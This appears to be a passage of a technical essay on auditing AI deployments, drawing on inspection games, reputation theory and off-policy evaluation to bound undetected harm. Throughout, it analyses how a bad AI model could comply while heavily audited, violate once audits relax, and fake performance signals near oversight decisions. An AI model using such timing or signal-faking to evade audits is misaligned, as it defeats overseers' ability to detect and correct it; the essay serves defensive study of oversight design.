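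This number bounds the harm from every behaviour that the model of the deployment allows. On the last task, choosing at random between options gives an average harm, which cannot exceed that of the worst option. With the last task bounded, the same argument applies to the task before it, and so on back to the first. The bound therefore covers an AI model that violates at random, one that watches every audit, and one that never violates. It can fail if the list of options is incomplete, or if the AI model has information about coming audits that the protocol state leaves out.

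The adaptive rule from the previous section audited half of all tasks until two audits in a row were clean, and 10% after that. Suppose now that the first catch ends the deployment. At the low rate, a violation goes undetected with probability 90%. Suppose also that a deployment is still at the high rate, with one clean audit so far and two tasks left. If the model violates immediately, it goes undetected with probability 50%. If it complies, there is a 50% chance of an audit, which would lower the rate and let a violation on the last task go undetected with probability 90%. Without that audit, the probability on the last task is still 50%. Waiting therefore gives the model a 70% chance overall, which is worse for the overseers. Over 100 tasks from the start, the worst-case probability of undetected harm is practically 90%, compared with only about 55% for a model that violates on a constant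 1% of tasks. The closer auditing at the start barely reduces the worst case, because the model can comply until it ends.

For rules like this one, where the first catch ends the deployment and audits are perfect, the worst case depends on the lowest audit rate that the model can reach. This changes the ranking of the schedules for 1,000 tasks and an average of 300 audits:

| Audit schedule | Chance of undetected harm at a constant violation rate of 0.001 | Worst case |
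|---|---|---|
| Every one of the first 300 tasks, then none | 37% | 100% |
| 50% in the first half, 10% in the second | 41% | 90% |
| 30% throughout | 44% | 70% |
| 10% in the first half, 50% in the second | 47% | 90% |
| None until the last 300 tasks, then all of them | 50% | 100% |

The audit schedule that works best against a model that ignores oversight is among the worst against a model that responds to it. No rule that averages 300 audits can bring the worst-case chance of escaping an audit below 70%, because a model that picks one task at random in advance already escapes 70% of the time.

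The response to a catch matters just as much. If the deployment continues after each catch, a model can keep trying, and over many tasks the worst-case chance that it succeeds approaches certainty unless the overseers audit everything. In the four-period game with b = 1, an inspectee who is willing to violate in every period, for a reward of 1 each time, gains 1.2 on average if the first catch ends the game. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, solves a version in which the game continues, and its formula gives a gain of 2.125. The inspector's best timing also changes in that version: an inspector with only one inspection should use it in the first period half of the time, even if there are twenty periods to cover.

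### Why the inspector can ignore past undetected violations

A real inspector can't know whether the inspectee committed a violation in a period without an inspection. The state of the two-by-two game includes k, the number of violations the inspectee may still commit, but von Stengel showed that the inspector doesn't need to know it. Neither k nor the rewards appear in the formula for p, the best chance of inspecting, which depends only on the periods left, the inspections left and the penalty factor. After a period without an inspection, the inspector should therefore do the same whether k or k − 1 violations remain.

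When the inspectee intends only one violation, the inspector loses nothing by acting as if it were still to come, because if it has already happened, there is nothing left to prevent. With several violations, the result holds if and only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, given the model's other assumptions. Von Stengel found no better intuitive explanation for this than the algebra of the proof. Suppose the penalty is always 1, while the first violation is worth 1 and the second is worth 3. With two periods and one inspection left, the inspector should inspect now with probability 1/3 if the first violation is still to come and the inspectee has time for no more than one success, but with probability 3/7 if only the second remains. The inspector would therefore need to know whether the first violation had already happened.

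The result also keeps the calculation small, because there are only about n·m·k combinations of periods, inspections and intended violations, whereas the number of possible inspection histories grows exponentially. For example, there are more than 10²⁶⁰ ways to choose which 300 of 1,000 tasks to audit.

### Committing to a random schedule

So far the inspector has gained from catching a violation, but overseers would normally prefer that no violation happened. This creates a credibility problem for the threat to inspect. If the inspectee were certain to comply, the inspector would have no reason to spend effort on inspecting, and the inspectee can work this out. So unless the inspector can commit to inspections in advance, the only equilibrium has the inspectee sometimes violating.

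Michael Maschler proposed a solution in the 1960s, and von Stengel extended it to several violations. The inspector announces the inspection probabilities in advance, then decides whether to inspect each time by using a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose odds the inspectee can verify. The best probabilities are the same as before, but the inspectee now complies for as long as any inspections remain. The inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying at these probabilities, but the inspector could make complying strictly better by inspecting slightly more often.

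To see what this is worth, return to the four periods with b = 1. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and a = 0.5 from a caught one. The results are:

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected violation | 77% | 60% |
| Caught violation | 17% | 0% |
| Inspector's expected loss | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Inspectee's expected gain | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Commitment also makes penalties useful. In this example, the inspector's loss is 3/(4 − a) without commitment and 3/(4 + b) with it, where b is the penalty factor. Raising b from 1 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.33 if the inspector can commit, but otherwise doesn't change it.

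In the one-period game, raising the penalty for a caught violation from 1 to 4 lowers the inspection rate needed to keep the inspectee indifferent from two thirds to one third. The inspectee still violates a quarter of the time, because that rate depends on the inspector's payoffs, so the chance of an undetected violation doubles from 1/12 to 1/6. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same "paradox of penalties" for an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. Overseers who quietly cut back on audits in response to good behaviour are in the same position as the inspector who cannot commit.

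Announcing the probabilities of inspection is very different from announcing the dates, which is what happens when a polluter can read the monitoring schedule in advance. If the inspectee in the four-period game knew the date of the only inspection, it could violate in another period and succeed every time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

All of these results rely on what *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls perfect capture, meaning that an inspection always catches a violation in progress. Avenhaus and Krieger analyzed Dresher's game with inspections that sometimes miss violations. In the four-period example, the inspectee's gain rises from 0.60 to 0.65 if inspections miss 20% of violations, to 0.75 if they miss half, and to 0.90 if they miss 80%.

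The solution also changes form when the chance of detection crosses 1/(1 + b). Above this threshold, an inspectee who expects an inspection prefers to comply. Below it, the inspectee prefers to violate even during an inspection, so a violation at some point is certain, and the inspector can do no better than spread the inspections evenly. Human reviewers in Anthropic's test had detection rates of 17% early in a session and 5% later. At those rates, an inspection would deter a calculating opponent only if the penalty were about five times the reward early on and nineteen times later. The theory is less complete for other kinds of audit game. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for agents who misreport strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

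The assumed payoffs are harder to defend than the assumption of perfect detection, because detection can at least be measured. Nobody knows what penalty factor would describe an AI model, or whether any would. The schedule for b = 1 limits the chance of an undetected violation to 60% if the penalty is enough to make the inspectee wait. If the inspectee instead violates in the first period, the chance is 80%, which is worse than the 75% under an even spread. Overseers who care only about deployment-level safety can avoid guessing by setting b = 0. The even spread is then optimal, and the chance of an undetected violation is at most 1 − m/n, whatever the model's incentives. This bound still assumes that the deployment ends the first time a violation is caught.

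The result also depends on whether the inspectee can choose never to violate. If it has to violate at some point in the four-period game, even when inspection is certain in the only period left, its gain falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the even spread becomes optimal. A red team told to attack in every rehearsal is in this weaker position, while a deployed model could decide not to attack.

Assuming that the inspectee can see inspections is cautious. An inspectee who cannot see them has fewer strategies, so the worst case calculated for one who can is still a valid bound, though it may be too pessimistic. Overseers can also make watching useless by deciding on each inspection independently. If every period has a 1/4 chance of an inspection, the inspectee cannot use past inspections to predict later ones, and the gain of an inspectee who watches drops from 0.6 to 0.5. However, this makes the workload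 unpredictable. Deployments would still average one inspection, but 32% would have none and 26% would have two or more.

Real opponents may also calculate badly. Kolokoltsov and Yang describe an earlier model in which inspectees don't optimise at all, and sometimes copy someone else's behaviour after comparing their results from the last period. Such mistakes cannot raise the chance of undetected harm above the bound from backward induction, because that bound holds however the inspectee behaves. But they can undermine the benefits of commitment. The 60% figure assumes that the inspectee understands the announced odds and acts on them. An inspectee who misjudges the odds and violates in the first period will go undetected 80% of the time.

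There is little evidence on how closely real inspectees follow the theory. Much of the work on inspection games played over time grew out of nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has to detect the diversion of material in time. Another large group of models covers customs officers trying to catch smugglers crossing a strait. Avenhaus and Krieger could find no real application of these models in the open literature, though they suspected that some were confidential.

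## What a clean record shows about a system

In inspection games, the inspector knows that the inspectee will break the rules whenever it benefits from doing so. Overseers of an AI deployment don't know whether their system would do the same. Many try to find out by auditing heavily at first, then auditing less once enough audits have come back clean. How much they learn this way depends on how a bad system would have behaved during those audits.

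### Updating trust with Bayes' rule

Call a system bad if it would commit a serious violation at some point in the deployment, given the opportunity, and good if it never would. Before seeing any results, the overseers put some probability g on the system being bad, which is called the prior. Let q be the chance that a bad system would get through the audits with a clean record. A good system always does. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system with a clean record is bad:

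gq / (gq + 1 − g)

The numerator is the probability that a system is bad and has a clean record, and the denominator is the probability that a system, good or bad, has a clean record. The length of the record affects the result only through q.

Suppose the prior probability that a system is bad is 10%, and the overseers audit each of its first 300 tasks and find nothing. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are good and 100 are bad. If bad systems violate on 1% of audited tasks and audits are perfect, each bad system has a 0.99³⁰⁰ or 4.9% chance of passing, so about five of the 100 pass. The probability that a system with a clean record is bad is therefore 5 in 905, or about 0.5%.

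If bad systems instead behave well while every task is audited, all 100 pass and the probability stays at 10%. If half of them do this and the other half commit violations on 1% of tasks, about 52 pass and the probability is 5.5%. The overseers see the same 300 clean audits in each case.

To get from trust to risk, suppose the overseers now cut the audit rate to 10%, and the first catch ends the deployment. Thousands of tasks remain, so a bad system will almost certainly try something, and it has a 90% chance of getting away with its first violation. The chance of undetected harm is therefore 0.9 times the probability that the system is bad:

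| Share of bad systems that wait | Probability of a bad system after 300 clean audits | After 1,000 clean audits | Chance of undetected harm if overseers relax after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Half | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 9.0% |

If no bad system waits for oversight to weaken before misbehaving, another 700 clean audits cut the probability that a system is bad by a factor of about a thousand, but if half of bad systems wait, the same audits barely change it. Clean audits can only rule out the bad systems that don't wait, so beyond some point a longer record can't lower the probability further. If g is the prior probability that a system is bad and h is the share of bad systems that wait, the probability can't fall below gh/(gh + 1 − g).

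The clean record also changes which bad systems are left. If half of the bad systems wait, about 95% of those that pass will have waited. An analyst who applies the violation rate of caught systems to the systems that passed is therefore using a rate from the wrong group.

Weak audits also raise q, even if no system is delaying its violations. If audits catch only 17% of violations, as the human reviewers did early in Anthropic's test, a bad system that violates on 1% of tasks passes all 300 audits 60% of the time. A clean record then lowers the probability that the system is bad only from 10% to 6.3%.

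### Building credibility in order to use it

Economists have studied the waiting strategy since the early 1980s under the name of reputation, which is what others believe about a player's hidden motives or habits. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, started from a puzzle about a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. Fighting a competitor loses money, so on the usual reasoning the store should never fight, and every competitor should enter. In their model, if competitors see even a slight chance that the store likes to fight, a store that doesn't like it still gains by fighting early on, because this scares off later competitors. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, notes that competitors in this model stay away until the last few periods, and that the number of those periods doesn't grow with the length of the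 game.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applied the idea to trust. An adviser gives information to a decision maker, who must decide whether to rely on it without knowing whether the adviser shares their interests or opposes them. After acting, the decision maker finds out whether the advice was right. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate or useful. A hostile adviser has a reason to do this too, because its lies are more effective once people believe it, and at some point it gains more by using its credibility to deceive than by maintaining it.

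The argument depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that a friendly adviser always tells the truth, as Morris explains in *Political Correctness* (2001), so accurate advice never counts against anyone. The second is that the relationship lasts long enough for a reputation to be worth having. The third is that the hostile adviser can choose when to lie. A system that misbehaves at random, like the factory line in the inspection standards, can't behave well now in order to be trusted later, so the 0.5% in the example is correct for it.

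In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) describe a board that hires someone for each of five periods. One candidate is safe and always gives the board a payoff of 0.5. The other is risky and gives it 1 by following a good policy or 0 by following a bad one. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the risky candidate is a good type, who prefers the good policy, rather than a bad type, who prefers the bad one. For a single period, the board should hire the safe candidate, because the risky one's expected payoff is only 1/3. But the bad type values being hired, so in the five-period game both types follow the good policy for the first three periods. The board hires the risky candidate each time, and its belief stays at 1/3 because both types act the same way. In the fourth period, the bad type follows the good policy half of the time, so if the board sees the good policy again, its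 belief rises to 1/2. In the last period, the bad type follows the bad policy.

The board therefore learns nothing from the first three periods. It learns something from the fourth only because the bad type might have revealed itself by then. Over the five periods, there is a 50% chance that the board ends up with the bad policy while the risky candidate is in the job, and all of this risk falls in the last two periods. A forecast based on the first three periods would have put this risk at zero.

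### Predicting conduct without learning the type

A long clean record gives observers good reason to expect more of the same. Wolitzky presents a bound on how often they can doubt that a party will behave well while its record stays clean. Suppose they start out 90% sure that the party is of the type that always behaves well. Each time it behaves well when they had put the chance of that below 99%, their confidence that it is this type grows by a factor of at least 1/0.99, by Bayes' rule. That confidence can't exceed 100%, so this can happen at most ten times. After that, they expect good behaviour with at least 99% confidence every time, as long as the record stays clean.

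This only predicts conduct, though, and it holds just as well if the party is bad and everyone expects it to behave for now. Whether the party is good or bad matters once the observers' confidence leads them to do something new. Wolitzky describes an observer who suspects that the other side will behave until the observer starts to trust it and then turn hostile. No amount of good behaviour can remove this suspicion, because a hostile party following that strategy would behave just as well until it was trusted. An overseer about to cut audits for the first time is in this position, because every audit so far took place under the old rule.

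The value of a clean record also depends on how far back overseers can see. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky summarises, observers see only a limited number of past periods, and their trust grows gradually with the time since the last abuse. The other party abuses that trust whenever the visible record is completely clean, then rebuilds its reputation and does it again. Rules with a short memory are much easier to calculate with, as the factory schemes showed, but they also let this kind of opponent regain full trust on a predictable timetable. Schemes that move people between audit groups according to past compliance raise the same concern.

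### When the observed party can influence the signal

Besides whether a record is clean, overseers usually watch scores, error counts and other noisy measures. A bad system might give something up to improve these measures. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models this with an investor and a startup. Only the startup knows whether it is viable. The investor sees a noisy performance measure that grows steadily on average if the startup is viable. An unviable startup wants the funding to last as long as possible, but its measure has no such growth unless it secretly pays to fake it, for example by running promotions to inflate its user numbers. The investor wants to leave an unviable startup and keep a viable one, but gets chances to pull out only at random times.

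Let p be the investor's probability that the startup is unviable, ψ the ratio of signal to noise in the measure, and m the intensity of the faking, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect imitation. The size of the random movements in p is then proportional to

ψ(1 − m)p(1 − p)

so faking slows down learning. At m = 0.9, the average performance of the two types differs by only a tenth as much as it would without faking. Noise averages out with the square root of time, so the investor needs about a hundred times as long to become equally sure. In equilibrium m never quite reaches 1. If the investor expected perfect imitation, they would ignore the measure, and the startup would have no reason to pay for it.

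The paper studies equilibria in which both sides' choices depend only on p, and the model has exactly one. The investor pulls out once p passes a cutoff. An impatient startup never fakes, because it cares more about saving the cost today than about its reputation. A patient one fakes most when it is about to lose its funding. In the paper's numerical example, it starts faking when p reaches about 20%, fakes most at the cutoff of about 57%, and stops at about 63%. It doesn't fake below 20% because its position is secure, or above 63% because it has too little chance of recovering.

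Reported performance can rise just before a collapse. Ekmekci and colleagues give the example of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that reported a 470% increase in items sold in the third quarter of 2019. Its share price fell 75% the following April, after it admitted fabricating sales data. The case fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because they chose it for its fit. Good results are therefore weaker evidence when an AI system can tell that its overseers are close to a decision about it.

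A more precise measure doesn't always help. If the investor can act quickly, the startup responds to greater precision by faking more, and in the limit the investor does no better than with no measure at all. If the investor decides more slowly, the startup fakes less, and a precise measure soon reveals its type. If the investor alone becomes very patient, they eventually learn the startup's type before deciding, but if both sides become patient at comparable rates, the startup fakes at almost full intensity and the investor learns nothing useful.

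This last result depends on the investor being unable to promise not to use what they learn. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that deadlines, grace periods, extra screening, or large fines for faking might help. Fines only work on a party that minds them, and the penalty factor in the inspection games has the same problem. The model also assumes that the investor cares only about what type of startup it is, and gets nothing from good performance in the meantime. Overseers of an AI system do care about its performance in the meantime, so the model leaves out one of the main benefits of a clean period.

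### Why a clean record still has value

When a system behaves well in order to earn trust, the observer still benefits from the good behavior. Morris calls this the discipline effect and separates it from the sorting effect, which is what the observer learns about the other side's type. In the five-period hiring example there is hardly any sorting, yet the board's expected total payoff is about 4.2, compared with 2.5 if it always hired the safe candidate. If the board knew the risky candidate's type from the start, its payoff would be only about 3.3, because it would never hire the bad type and would lose the three periods in which that type would have behaved well.

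The board can tolerate this because a bad period does it little harm. If the board lost more than about 3.3 in each bad period and both sides still played the same way, it would have done better to hire the safe candidate throughout. Deployment-level safety is stricter still, since one serious undetected harm counts as failure whether it comes on task 500 or task 90,000. Postponing a violation improves deployment-level safety only if the violation then never happens, perhaps because the deployment ends first or the overseers find better ways to audit in the meantime.

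Some systems would also do worse by waiting. Suppose the overseers audit half of the first 300 tasks and 10% of the later ones, and a system that is caught once gets no further chances. A violation on the first task succeeds 50% of the time, and one after the change succeeds 90% of the time. Waiting is better only if the system values a success 300 tasks from now at more than 56% of a success today, which means discounting by less than about 0.2% per task. A system that expects a higher chance than that of being replaced or updated on each task would do better to act at once. If the trial were ten times as long, the limit would be about 0.02%. Long trials at a moderate audit rate can therefore expose systems that discount the future enough to act early. The trial in the first example couldn't do this, because every task was audited and a system had nothing to gain from acting early. Nobody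 knows how, or whether, an AI model would discount the future, so it is hard to say how many bad systems such a trial would catch.

Noise can work in the overseers' favour over very long periods. Wolitzky covers a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for parties whose actions others observe imperfectly. Once a strategic party has a strong reputation, a single bad signal hardly damages it, so the party sometimes gives in to temptation. These lapses add up, and eventually the reputation disappears. Until then, the same noise makes the lapses hard to detect. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is imperfect, and finds that opportunists could mislead a market repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because an honest mistake and a lie look the same afterwards. Eventual detection is therefore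 little help for a deployment where one violation is too many.

Caring too much about the record is also a risk. In Morris's version of the game, good advisers want to protect their reputations too, so they avoid advice that a biased adviser would give, even when it is correct. If they care enough about the future, their advice carries no information. *The Confidence Game* (2026) draws on the same reputation literature to study people who delegate tasks to AI agents. A good system that wanted to keep its record clean might similarly avoid useful actions that look suspicious, and its overseers would have less information about it.

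Evidence that the system can't influence is more useful than a longer clean record. Suppose good systems pass a test 95% of the time and bad ones pass it 20% of the time, whatever they try to do. If half of bad systems wait, 300 clean audits leave a 5.5% chance that the system is bad. Passing this one test lowers that chance to 1.2%, whereas another 700 clean audits lower it only to 5.3%. Such evidence could come from facts about how developers trained the system, or from a later review of old work using methods the system couldn't have anticipated. Establishing the 20% figure is hard because it requires trying the test on systems known to be bad and assuming that the unknown ones resemble them.

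Overseers can also try to make the record cover the situation they are worried about. In some of the models Wolitzky discusses, noise makes every possible history occur now and then, so a patient observer eventually learns the other side's whole strategy, including what it does when trusted. Overseers could do something similar by relaxing oversight for short, random periods and checking all the work from them afterwards. Clean results would then be evidence about behaviour under light oversight, but only if the system didn't expect the later check, because a system that expects to be checked isn't really under light oversight.

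### What a deployment estimate needs

To make a forecast, developers need the prior probability that the system is bad, the chance that a bad system would pass the audits, and the behaviour of the bad systems that pass once oversight changes. Before the deployment starts, they can average the forward recursion over good systems, bad systems that wait and bad systems that don't, weighted by their prior probabilities. They shouldn't apply Bayes' rule separately to this total, because the recursion already removes the systems that the overseers catch. With a 10% prior and half of bad systems waiting, the chance of undetected harm is 4.7% at the start. Among deployments still running after 300 clean audits, it is 5.0%, which is higher because it excludes the deployments that ended safely when the overseers caught a bad system.

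A clean record can supply part of the second input. If audits are reliable enough, it puts a statistical upper limit on how often the system commits violations under the oversight in force at the time. It can't show how many bad systems would have waited for the oversight to change, because a bad system that waits produces the same record as a good one. It also can't show what a waiting system does after the change, and the prior has to come from elsewhere.

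Developers who can't estimate these inputs precisely can at least report a range. Suppose the prior is between 1% and 10%, and between 10% and 100% of bad systems wait. After 300 clean audits, the chance of undetected harm under the relaxed rule is between about 0.13% and 9%. After 1,000 clean audits, the lower end falls to about 0.09%, but the upper end is still about 9%.

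## Using recorded audits to estimate failure rates and test a new rule

A record of past audits is harder to interpret if the audit rate changed. Suppose overseers audited a random 50% of the first 500 tasks in a deployment and a random 10% of the next 500, and found five violations in each half. In total, they found ten violations in 250 + 50 = 300 audits, or 3.3%.

That figure is too low because pooling the audits gives the first half five times as much weight as the second, although the two halves are equally long. In the first half, 5 of 250 audits found a violation, a rate of 2%, which implies about 10 violations in 500 tasks. In the second half, 5 of 50 audits found one, a rate of 10%, which implies about 50. The 1,000 tasks therefore contained about 60 violations, or 6%.

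### Weighting each find by its audit probability

Inverse-probability weighting gives the right answer in one step. It weights each violation found by 1/p, where p is the probability that the overseers would audit that task, so the estimated total is 5/0.5 + 5/0.1 = 60. A violation found at a 10% audit rate counts as ten, because on average the overseers skipped nine others like it.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the five finds in the second half.

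The method has three conditions, the first of which is that overseers select tasks for audit at random. If they had instead picked the 50 most suspicious tasks in the second half, they might have found every violation in that half. The true total would then be about 15 violations, or 1.5%, but the weighted estimate would still be 6%. Overseers can audit suspicious tasks more often, as long as they still use a random draw to decide which tasks to audit.

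They also need to know the probability of each draw. This probability can depend on earlier results, so the method works under an adaptive rule if the overseers record the audit rate in force at the time. In simulations in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Kato, Yasui and McAlinn, 2021), estimators that used the true probabilities were often less accurate than those that used estimated ones, apparently because true values close to zero made the weights unstable.

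Finally, the audits have to be reliable. If they catch only half of all violations, the true rate in the example is 12%, rather than the measured 6%. False alarms cause the opposite error. If audits wrongly flag 1% of harmless tasks, about one percentage point of the 6% comes from false alarms.

### Testing a new rule on old records

Overseers may also want to estimate how a different rule would have performed on the same tasks. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, and much of the work on it involves websites. A news site can record whether a visitor clicks on the story it shows them, but not whether they would have clicked on another.

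Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, define the value of a rule that depends on history. Let x be what the overseers know about a task, a what they do with it, r the result, and h the history so far. The value of a new rule π over T tasks is

V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where the average is over all the histories that the new rule could produce. The probability of any one history is the product, over its T tasks, of

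D(xₜ) × π(aₜ | xₜ, hₜ₋₁) × D(rₜ | xₜ, aₜ)

The three factors are the chance that this task arrives, the chance that the new rule chooses this action given the history, and the chance of this result given the task and the action. Only the second factor depends on the history. Earlier audits can therefore change what the overseers do next, but not which tasks arrive or how the model behaves on them.

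If r counts undetected violations, V is their expected number, which can be a poor guide to the safety of the whole deployment. In the invented deployment of 100,000 tasks, the expected number was about 13, but the chance of at least one undetected violation was only 13.5%. To estimate that chance, we need the distribution of whole histories as well as their average total.

The most obvious approach, the direct method, is to use the records to build a model that predicts the result of each action on each task, then run the new rule against those predictions. Simulating outcomes from estimated rates is a basic version. The direct method can evaluate any rule, but errors in the predictions directly affect the estimate.

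Inverse-probability weighting requires no predictions. The analyst multiplies each recorded result by the ratio of the new rule's probability of taking the recorded action to the old rule's probability. This works well for a single decision, but the weight for a whole history is the product of the ratios for every step, which can become very large.

For example, suppose the old rule audited each task with probability 1/2, and the new rule specifies exactly which tasks to audit given the results so far. A record's weight doubles with each task on which it matches the new rule. A record that matches on all 20 of its tasks has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, because only about one 20-task record in a million does so, and it has to represent all the others.

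Choosing a new rule close to the old one helps only when each record covers few tasks. If the audit rate changes from 50% to 40%, weighting reduces the effective number of records by a factor of about 2.2 when each record covers 20 tasks, and by a factor of about 10¹⁷ when each covers 1,000.

### Replaying the records

If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the history, we don't need to match whole histories. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a method called replay for records in which the old rule chose actions uniformly at random. Replay goes through the records one at a time and checks which action the new rule would choose, given the simulated history so far. If that action matches the recorded one, replay adds the record to the simulated history as its next step. Otherwise, it discards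 the record.

Li and colleagues proved that histories built this way have exactly the same distribution as histories from running the new rule live. With K possible actions, a history of T steps uses up K × T records on average. A 20-step history with two possible actions therefore uses up about 40 records instead of a million.

Audit records need a slightly different procedure because skipping a task hides its result. An audited task shows what would have happened whether it was audited or skipped, so the analyst can use only the audited tasks and randomly discard some of them so that every task had the same chance of inclusion. This is a form of rejection sampling. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the analyst would keep all 50 audits from the second half and a random fifth of the 250 from the first. On average this leaves 100 tasks with six violations, again a rate of 6%. The analyst can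 then run the new rule on these tasks, with fresh random draws to decide which ones it audits.

This would be enough for one replay of a 100-task deployment, but a reliable estimate needs more than one. Li and colleagues give an example of a rule that flips a coin at the start and then takes the same action forever. Its average payoff is 0.5, but any single run gives 0 or 1, however long it lasts. The invented deployment is similar because its first thousand tasks determine the audit rate for all the others. A hundred replays would estimate its 13.5% chance of harm with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, but would need ten million audited tasks if each replay used fresh ones.

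Li and colleagues tested replay on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news story for each visitor. Over ten days in November 2009, some visitors saw stories picked at random from about 20, which produced roughly 40 million records. Other visitors saw whichever story had the highest estimated click rate. Replaying that rule on the random records gave click rates very close to the rates it actually got with those other visitors, for individual stories and for each day.

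Li and colleagues also tested rules that learned from clicks as they ran. Editors sometimes forced a story onto the page without a record of it, so they could only check whether replay was off by the same factor for different rules. Over 16 days, the factors for two simple rules moved almost one for one, with a slope of 1.019. With a more complex rule, over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113. This is good evidence that replay can compare adaptive rules, but less direct evidence that it estimates their absolute performance accurately.

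### The doubly robust estimator

Thinning wastes records when the old rule strongly favoured some actions. The direct method uses every record but may be biased. A doubly robust estimator combines prediction with weighting. For each record, it takes the predicted result of the new rule and adds a correction:

(new probability / old probability) × (actual result − predicted result)

In the example of 1,000 tasks, suppose a crude model predicts a 3.3% chance of a violation on every task, or 33 in total. The first 250 audits should have found about 8.3 violations but found five, and dividing the shortfall by the audit probability of 0.5 lowers the total by about 7. The other 50 audits should have found about 1.7 but also found five, and dividing the excess by their audit probability of 0.1 raises the total by 33. The result is 60, as before, so using the known audit probabilities has corrected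 for the bad predictions. If instead the predictions are right and the probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors still average out to zero, whatever the weights. The estimator is therefore unbiased if either the predictions or the audit probabilities are right.

Dudík and colleagues extended this to rules that depend on history. Their algorithm builds a simulated history by accepting some records and rejecting others, as replay does. It differs in two ways:

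- Rejected records still count. Each one gives a doubly robust estimate of how the new rule would do at the current step.
- The algorithm accepts records more readily than unbiased sampling allows. A setting q controls roughly how often this happens, so a higher q gives longer histories but more bias.

Bias can build up because an early error changes the rest of the history. If ε limits the bias at each step, the error in the expected total is at most

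[T(T + 1)/2] × ε/(1 − ε)

With T = 300 and ε = 0.0001, this allows an error of up to 4.5 in the total.

To test the algorithm, Dudík and colleagues used 40,000 Reuters news articles that belonged to one or more of four categories. The rule under test was a classifier that guessed a category for each of 300 articles and retrained after every 15. The recorded choices came from a different rule, which favoured correct answers but gave every category some chance. Two thousand simulations on separate, fully labelled articles supplied the true error rate. The table gives the results of 50 trials in percentage points:

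| Method | Typical error | Bias | Spread between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Replay with rejection sampling | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Doubly robust, q = 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Doubly robust, q = 1% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Doubly robust, q = 5% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Doubly robust, q = 10% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

At its best setting, the doubly robust method had half the error of replay. But at q = 10% its error was almost three times that of the direct method, and the small spread of its estimates would have made them look precise. Dudík and colleagues left open how to choose q in practice.

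Replay produced only one 300-step history from each evaluation set, and no 500-step histories. A single history can still give a reasonable estimate of an average error rate, since it averages over 300 guesses. For deployment-level safety, it would provide only one data point, whether harm happened in that history.

The earlier *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) also reports a test on real web searches, with rules that did not change over time. From each set of about 20,000 records, rejection sampling kept about 900 and the new algorithm kept about 13,000. The test also compared estimates of the known performance of the rule that had produced the records. The direct method's estimate was 21% too high, the new algorithm's was 2.6% too low, and the estimate from plain inverse-probability weighting was within 1%. For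 rules that do not change over time, plain weighting may be good enough.

### What the records must contain

All of these methods except the direct method require the coverage condition. If the new rule could, after any history, take an action on some kind of task, the old rule must have had a positive probability of taking that action on that kind of task. For example, if the old overseers never sent code to a second reviewer, we can't learn from their records what a second reviewer would have caught. The direct method will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

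Audit rules whose action is certain given the past are a common problem for these methods. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, point out that their methods can't use records from such rules. One example is a rule to audit everything for a week after a catch and nothing otherwise. Kato (2021), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator from Non-stationary Logging Policy*, shows that some periods without audits are tolerable if the average audit probability converges. That result assumes that tasks and outcomes follow the same distribution in every period, so it would not hold for a model that behaves differently in weeks without audits.

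Coverage can also be too low to be useful. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives most patients a new drug with probability 1/5, but gives it to patients in a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Each treated patient in that group counts as 1,000 patients in the estimate. Similarly, if overseers audit one in a thousand tasks of some kind, each violation they find adds 1,000 violations to the estimate, and finding none is only weak evidence that violations are rare.

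For audits, it is enough for every kind of task to have had some chance of being audited. The condition formally requires some chance of skipping tasks too, but each audit already shows whether there was a violation, and so what skipping the task would have let through. Records from a rule that audits everything can therefore support an estimate for a rule that skips some tasks. This assumes the model would have done the same thing without the audit. The 300 tasks in the previous section were all audited, but they can't reveal a system that behaves well only until oversight weakens.

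Recorded audits also cover only the past. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that standard estimators describe how a new rule would have done in the past, so their forecasts are biased if conditions are drifting. Their estimator gives weight to past records that share a recurring feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season, and uses predictions for the rest. This could help if the tasks follow a weekly cycle. An update to the AI model is harder to handle, because the old records contain nothing like it.

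### Limits after a clean record

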